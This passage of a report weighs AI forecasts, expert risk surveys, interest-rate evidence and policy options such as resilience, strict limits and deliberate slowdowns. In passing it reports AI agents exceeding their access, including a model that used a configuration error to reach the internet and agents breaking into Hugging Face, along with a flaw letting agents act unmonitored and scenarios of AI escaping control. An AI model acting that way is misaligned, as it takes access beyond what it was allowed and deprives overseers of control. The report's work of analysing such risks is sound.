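| 2 times | 5 months (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 8 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |

Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The November update adds several other extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 or 2028. But they rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they would probably all be wrong if that data were misleading.

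Others who took the METR report seriously were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. By contrast, Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls such a short timeline an outlier, because even most people worried about AI takeover think the most extreme risks are a few years away.

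The best reason to doubt the 2027 dates is Naam's evidence on real research tasks inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. A superhuman researcher in 2027 therefore looks possible, but the forecast looks too confident.

### How large an economic change do experts expect?

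Many well-known growth figures, including those in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, come without a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel more broadly how AI would compare with earlier technologies by 2040.

On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would be comparable in importance to electricity, a 24 percent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

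These answers fit poorly with the panel's dates for AGI. Experts gave a 35 percent chance (24 plus 11) of a change at least as large as agriculture by 2040, but their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. Either they think AI could transform the world without meeting the institute's strict definition of AGI, or they did not check one answer against the other. Comparing an average with a median may also explain part of the gap.

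The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, according to Portfolio. That is more than the 12 percent in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. It does not imply a boom, though, because growth also depends on how much AI helps in each of those hours.

### What does a 10 percent chance of catastrophe mean?

Several well-known estimates of AI risk are 10 percent, but they refer to quite different events.

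Respondents to the AI Impacts survey estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was 18.3 percent. The main version of the question set no deadline, and it included outcomes in which everyone survives but people permanently lose power.

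*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the next five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 percent without more safeguards, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The survey defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single large hurricane can cause that much financial damage.

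Individual researchers' estimates differ even more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

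Estimates with different deadlines are easier to compare as monthly risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the formula:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−monthly risk × number of months)

A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent in a year. Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is equivalent to a steady risk of about 0.09 percent a month, and Williams's 70 percent over three years to 3.3 percent a month. Williams's monthly risk is therefore 38 times Hubinger's, although the total risk is only 7 times as high. This comparison is rough, because the real risk would change as AI became more capable and Williams's estimate assumes that nobody acts.

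Superforecasters have given much lower figures. Hadshar describes a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated existential risks for four months. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Both figures exclude futures in which people survive but lose control.

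A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Hanania concludes from this in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models asked the same question gave a typical answer of about 10 percent. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the models learned from text that discusses these surveys.

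### Who chooses to answer?

Only about 10 percent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded to its survey. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives good reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to think this bias was small in 2023. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. The response rate has since fallen from 15 to 10 percent, so these checks are less reassuring for the newest results. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

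In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the researchers told "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. This doesn't necessarily contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Grace also notes that the University College London survey had a response rate of only 4 percent.

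Self-selection is a larger problem for the study of 272 experts. Of the 826 people invited directly or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 finished the study. The other 109 participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks.

Opinions on slowing AI development are similarly hard to track. In December 2024, 34 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said a slower pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and another 34 percent said a faster pace would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is unclear.

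### How accurate were earlier forecasts?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts put it at 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events with a 2 percent chance should sometimes happen, but a more recent forecast also looks too low.

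In spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

This record is a reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than the panel does. It is much weaker evidence about jobs or growth, because AI can do well on a test years before firms use it effectively.

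*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on measures they could quantify. For example, they had predicted that the best model would score 85 percent on a leading coding test by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 percent. Their forecast of $18 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. Most of their qualitative predictions, such as unreliable personal assistants and increasingly useful coding agents, were on schedule.

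If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the events the scenario places between April 2025 and December 2027 would take until mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent, and in August the project put it at 70 to 90 percent. By November, its members had calculated from METR's report that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

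That is a respectable record for such a detailed story, but the forecasters graded themselves. The 2025 predictions also mostly extended existing trends, so getting them roughly right is little evidence of whether an AI will deceive its developers in 2027.

AI forecasts have long been wrong in both directions. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within 20 years. In 2024, Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The sceptic Gary Marcus wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2024, he expected generative AI to collapse financially within months, but investment kept growing for two more years.

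Simon's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it isn't evidence that AGI is still far away. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested in the usual way, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes to judge who is well calibrated, meaning whose 10 percent predictions come true about 10 percent of the time.

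### What do interest rates imply?

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using financial markets instead of surveys. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) should be high if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction.

1. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then.
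2. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save, since they won't be around to spend the money.
3. In both cases, people lend less and try to borrow more.
4. Borrowers then have to offer higher real interest rates to attract the remaining savings.

When they first made this argument in early 2023, the ten-year real rate in the United States was below 2 percent. They concluded that investors considered both outcomes unlikely in the next few decades. They also found that countries with higher expected growth have tended to have higher real rates, which supports the first step of the argument.

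A low rate can rule out some beliefs much better than others. Suppose savers think there is some chance that a bond's payout will be worthless to them, because they will be dead or so rich that the money won't matter. They will need extra interest to make up for it:

| Chance that the payout will be worthless | Extra interest per year, 10-year bond | Extra interest per year, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
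| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

If investors believed there was a 50 percent chance of such an outcome within ten years, ten-year bonds would yield far more than they do. But a 10 percent chance over 30 years would add only 0.4 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among ordinary bond market movements. Interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't share the AI Futures Project's expectations, but almost no evidence about whether they see a small risk of catastrophe.

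Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release. If investors had taken each new model as a sign that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen.

Long-term government bond yields rose in 2026, but inflation, the Federal Reserve's rate increase, government debt and heavy borrowing by AI companies are more ordinary explanations than a belief in transformative AI. Borrowing for AI can raise real rates even if lenders expect only normal profits from data centres. To detect a belief in transformative AI, an economist would have to look for a rise in inflation-protected yields that these causes could not explain.

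Investors could also be wrong. Few of the people who expect AGI soon are rich enough to move the bond market, and most investors may never have considered the question. The argument also depends on savers sharing in the growth. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.

### Combining the probabilities

Forecasters often estimate the chance of a takeover by multiplying the chance of AGI by the chance of a takeover if AGI arrives. The numbers below are examples, not forecasts.

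| Chance of AGI by a given date | Chance that such an AGI takes over | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

Doubling either input doubles the result, but in practice the second input matters more because people disagree about it much more. Going from a fairly sceptical view of AGI to near-certainty raises the result from 2.5 to 9 percent, while increasing the estimate for takeover from 2 to 50 percent raises it from 1 to 25 percent.

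The two inputs may also depend on each other, because developers would have less time to make AGI safe if it arrived soon. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 30 percent chance of arriving later but before the deadline. If the risk of takeover is 20 percent in the early case and 5 percent in the late case, the total risk is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 percent. Most of that risk comes from early AGI, even though late AGI is more likely.

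Multiplying probabilities from different surveys can give misleading results. For example, multiplying a 50 percent chance of AGI by the 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI Impacts' survey would be a mistake, because the 10 percent already allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives. If only AGI could cause such a catastrophe, a researcher who gives AGI a 50 percent chance and the catastrophe a 10 percent chance overall must think the catastrophe has a 20 percent chance of happening if AGI arrives.

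## Which plans make sense across several of these futures?

Governments have to set AI policy while forecasters still disagree widely about the odds of each future. They can estimate the probabilities and choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, or set the probabilities aside and choose the policy they would regret least if things went badly. These two rules can lead to different policies.

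### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Suppose a government can add no new measures, invest in resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm), or put strict limits on the most powerful systems. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst).

| Policy | Slow progress | Rapid progress under control | AI that can escape control | Expected loss | Largest regret |
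|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 0 | 30 | 100 | 19 | 80 |
| Resilience | 5 | 10 | 60 | 12 | 40 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 30 |

The expected losses are based on a 60 percent chance of slow progress, a 30 percent chance of rapid progress under control and a 10 percent chance of AI that can escape control. Resilience has the lowest expected loss, at 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 12.

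Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for the future that actually happens. If AI can escape control, strict limits are the best policy, with a loss of 20. A government that had chosen resilience would then have a regret of 40. Strict limits never produce a regret above 30, so they are the best choice under the second rule.

Both rules have weaknesses. Expected loss depends on the disputed probabilities. If slow progress stays twice as likely as rapid progress under control, strict limits become the better choice once the chance of AI that can escape control passes one in three. The regret rule avoids this problem, but it gives a very unlikely future as much influence as a likely one, and changing a single loss estimate can change the result. If strict limits delayed so many new medicines that their loss under rapid progress was 55 instead of 40, their largest regret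 would be 45 and the rule would favor resilience instead.

An irreversible outcome changes the comparison much more, because people who permanently lose control can never correct the mistake. Suppose this multiplies the losses in the third future by a hundred, to 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000. Strict limits then have the lowest expected loss if the probability of that future is above about 0.5 percent, and they still have the lowest regret.

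But strict limits could do permanent damage too, because a government that decides who may use powerful AI could use that authority to stay in power. If the limits carried a 1 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, also counted as a loss of 10,000, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 3 percent. Nobody can measure either risk that precisely, so people who agree on the method can still reach opposite conclusions.

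Governments can also change course as they learn more. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which developments would require a change of plan, such as AI completing multiweek software projects alone or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They would base help for displaced workers on observed job losses, but base safety measures on what models can do. AI companies hold most of the data on how far they have automated their own research, so a government can use the research automation trigger only if companies share the figures and someone independent checks them.

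### Resilience or restriction?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience and argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesperson from a scammer, but an email filter or a bank may still stop the scam. They warn that restricting access to powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies. If everyone then relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect everyone at once.

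The AI Futures Project disputes their view that people can manage the risks by controlling AI without aligning it. It also rejects leaving speculative or distant risks for later. People who expect a fast takeover want limits before dangerous systems exist, because society can recover from a disaster only if people are still in charge afterwards. Laws can take years to pass, so a government that waited for clear proof of danger might act too late.

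Scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations illustrate both dangers. In one ending of "Plateau", a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download. A research group breaks the model's guardrails, and criminals use it for ransomware attacks on shops, logistics networks and local governments. Governments then ban the publication of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed models. In "Big AI", the United States moves to restrict open models earlier, after a series of deepfake crises. In one ending of that scenario, a handful of firms become too powerful for governments to challenge.

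The case for resilience is stronger for harms that society can survive and learn from, such as fraud and most cyberattacks, than for those where a single failure could be permanent, where the case for limits is better. Supporters of open models also have a reason to build defences early, because weak defences led to the restrictions they wanted to avoid in the ransomware ending of "Plateau".

### What both sides accept

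In July 2025, people from both camps attended a workshop and spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed to find any. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, then set out what they and members of the *AI 2027* team both support:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
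- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models both during and after training.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger protection.
- Governments should employ experts who can track AI progress and test models.
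- AI should generally spread through the economy, partly because defenders will learn to use it.
- Governments should watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret.

The agreement is weaker for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. *AI 2027* expects other controls to fail against such systems unless developers solve alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those controls. The list also leaves open what should happen if an auditor finds a dangerous model.

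In 2025, everyone involved thought AI this capable would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and his colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. That change makes the shared policies more urgent for their side but gives neither side a reason to drop them.

### Slowing down on purpose

In a deliberate slowdown, AI would keep improving, but companies or governments would hold back the fastest progress to give safety work time to catch up. Unlike in a stall or a crash, people would choose when to slow down and how to use the time.

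In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He came to support slowing down after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He proposed that AI companies admit permanent outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

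The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

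OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, less than two weeks later, after cutting off internet access and having teams of AI agents attack its new defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The pause produced useful security work, though outsiders can't yet judge how much safer the company became.

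Anthropic's own delay came later, when it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop its successors. But the company had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so its customers would hardly have noticed a slowdown.

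In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation but describes a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He wants mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a speed limit on AI that builds its successors. The initial waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, and regulators could block training or release.

A waiting period would slow progress most when progress was fastest. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, each helping to build the next, and all this work stops during the wait. A 14-day wait per generation would slow progress by 10 percent, and a 90-day wait by 43 percent. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, a 90-day wait would slow progress by 75 percent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue working with older models.

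On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI developers preserve human freedom and agency by agreeing on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

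### Competition, cost and enforcement

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei calls his company's six-week delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But nearly nine such delays would be needed to gain one of the extra years he wants.

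Slowing down also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it doesn't know whether other developers follow similar standards. An agreement to slow down together would spread the burden among developers, but competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

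Any agreement would need a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the limits.

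Evaluators embedded in AI companies could help. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies, wanting to protect trade secrets, have not given the full access they promised. He also worries that companies could comply with a reporting law without becoming safer. His criticism is a good reason to give auditors the power to delay a model, since a critical report alone may change nothing.

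Governments have shown little enthusiasm. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, may pass an AI bill, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) says the White House may resist. The bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

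Some critics think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries instead that strict rules would let the largest companies shut out competitors, and he says Amodei offers nothing on how to restrain the officials who enforce them. A law could reduce the harm to competition by exempting small developers, but they would still face the rules if they tried to catch up.

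For now, the slowdown consists mainly of short delays that companies chose and can end whenever they like. These delays are evidence that a frontier developer can stop for a few weeks and survive, but only weak evidence that the whole industry could slow down for a year.

### Measures that help in most futures

Incident reporting requires companies to tell authorities about serious accidents and near misses. If AI has only a modest impact, the reports help engineers fix ordinary faults. If AI becomes dangerous, they may provide an early warning. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so there is already plenty to learn from. Reporting would not help if an AI took over suddenly without making visible mistakes first, but it is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent.

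Stronger infrastructure would be useful even if the attackers were human. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Governments could pay for faster repairs to such software, and for backup systems that work without AI. These measures would make a takeover harder and a gradual loss of control easier to reverse. If a rapid transformation went well, some of the money would be wasted, because trustworthy AI could soon do the same repairs far more cheaply.

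Outside evaluation helps most when AI is advancing quickly, since evaluators can look for hidden goals, secret loyalties and signs that AI is accelerating its own development. It would be largely wasted if progress stalled and models never became dangerous. Even then, ten evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost only $5 million a year, or 1 percent of the cost of a $500 million training run. If AI companies paid the evaluators, a market crash could cut off their funding, so governments would do better to guarantee the money in advance.
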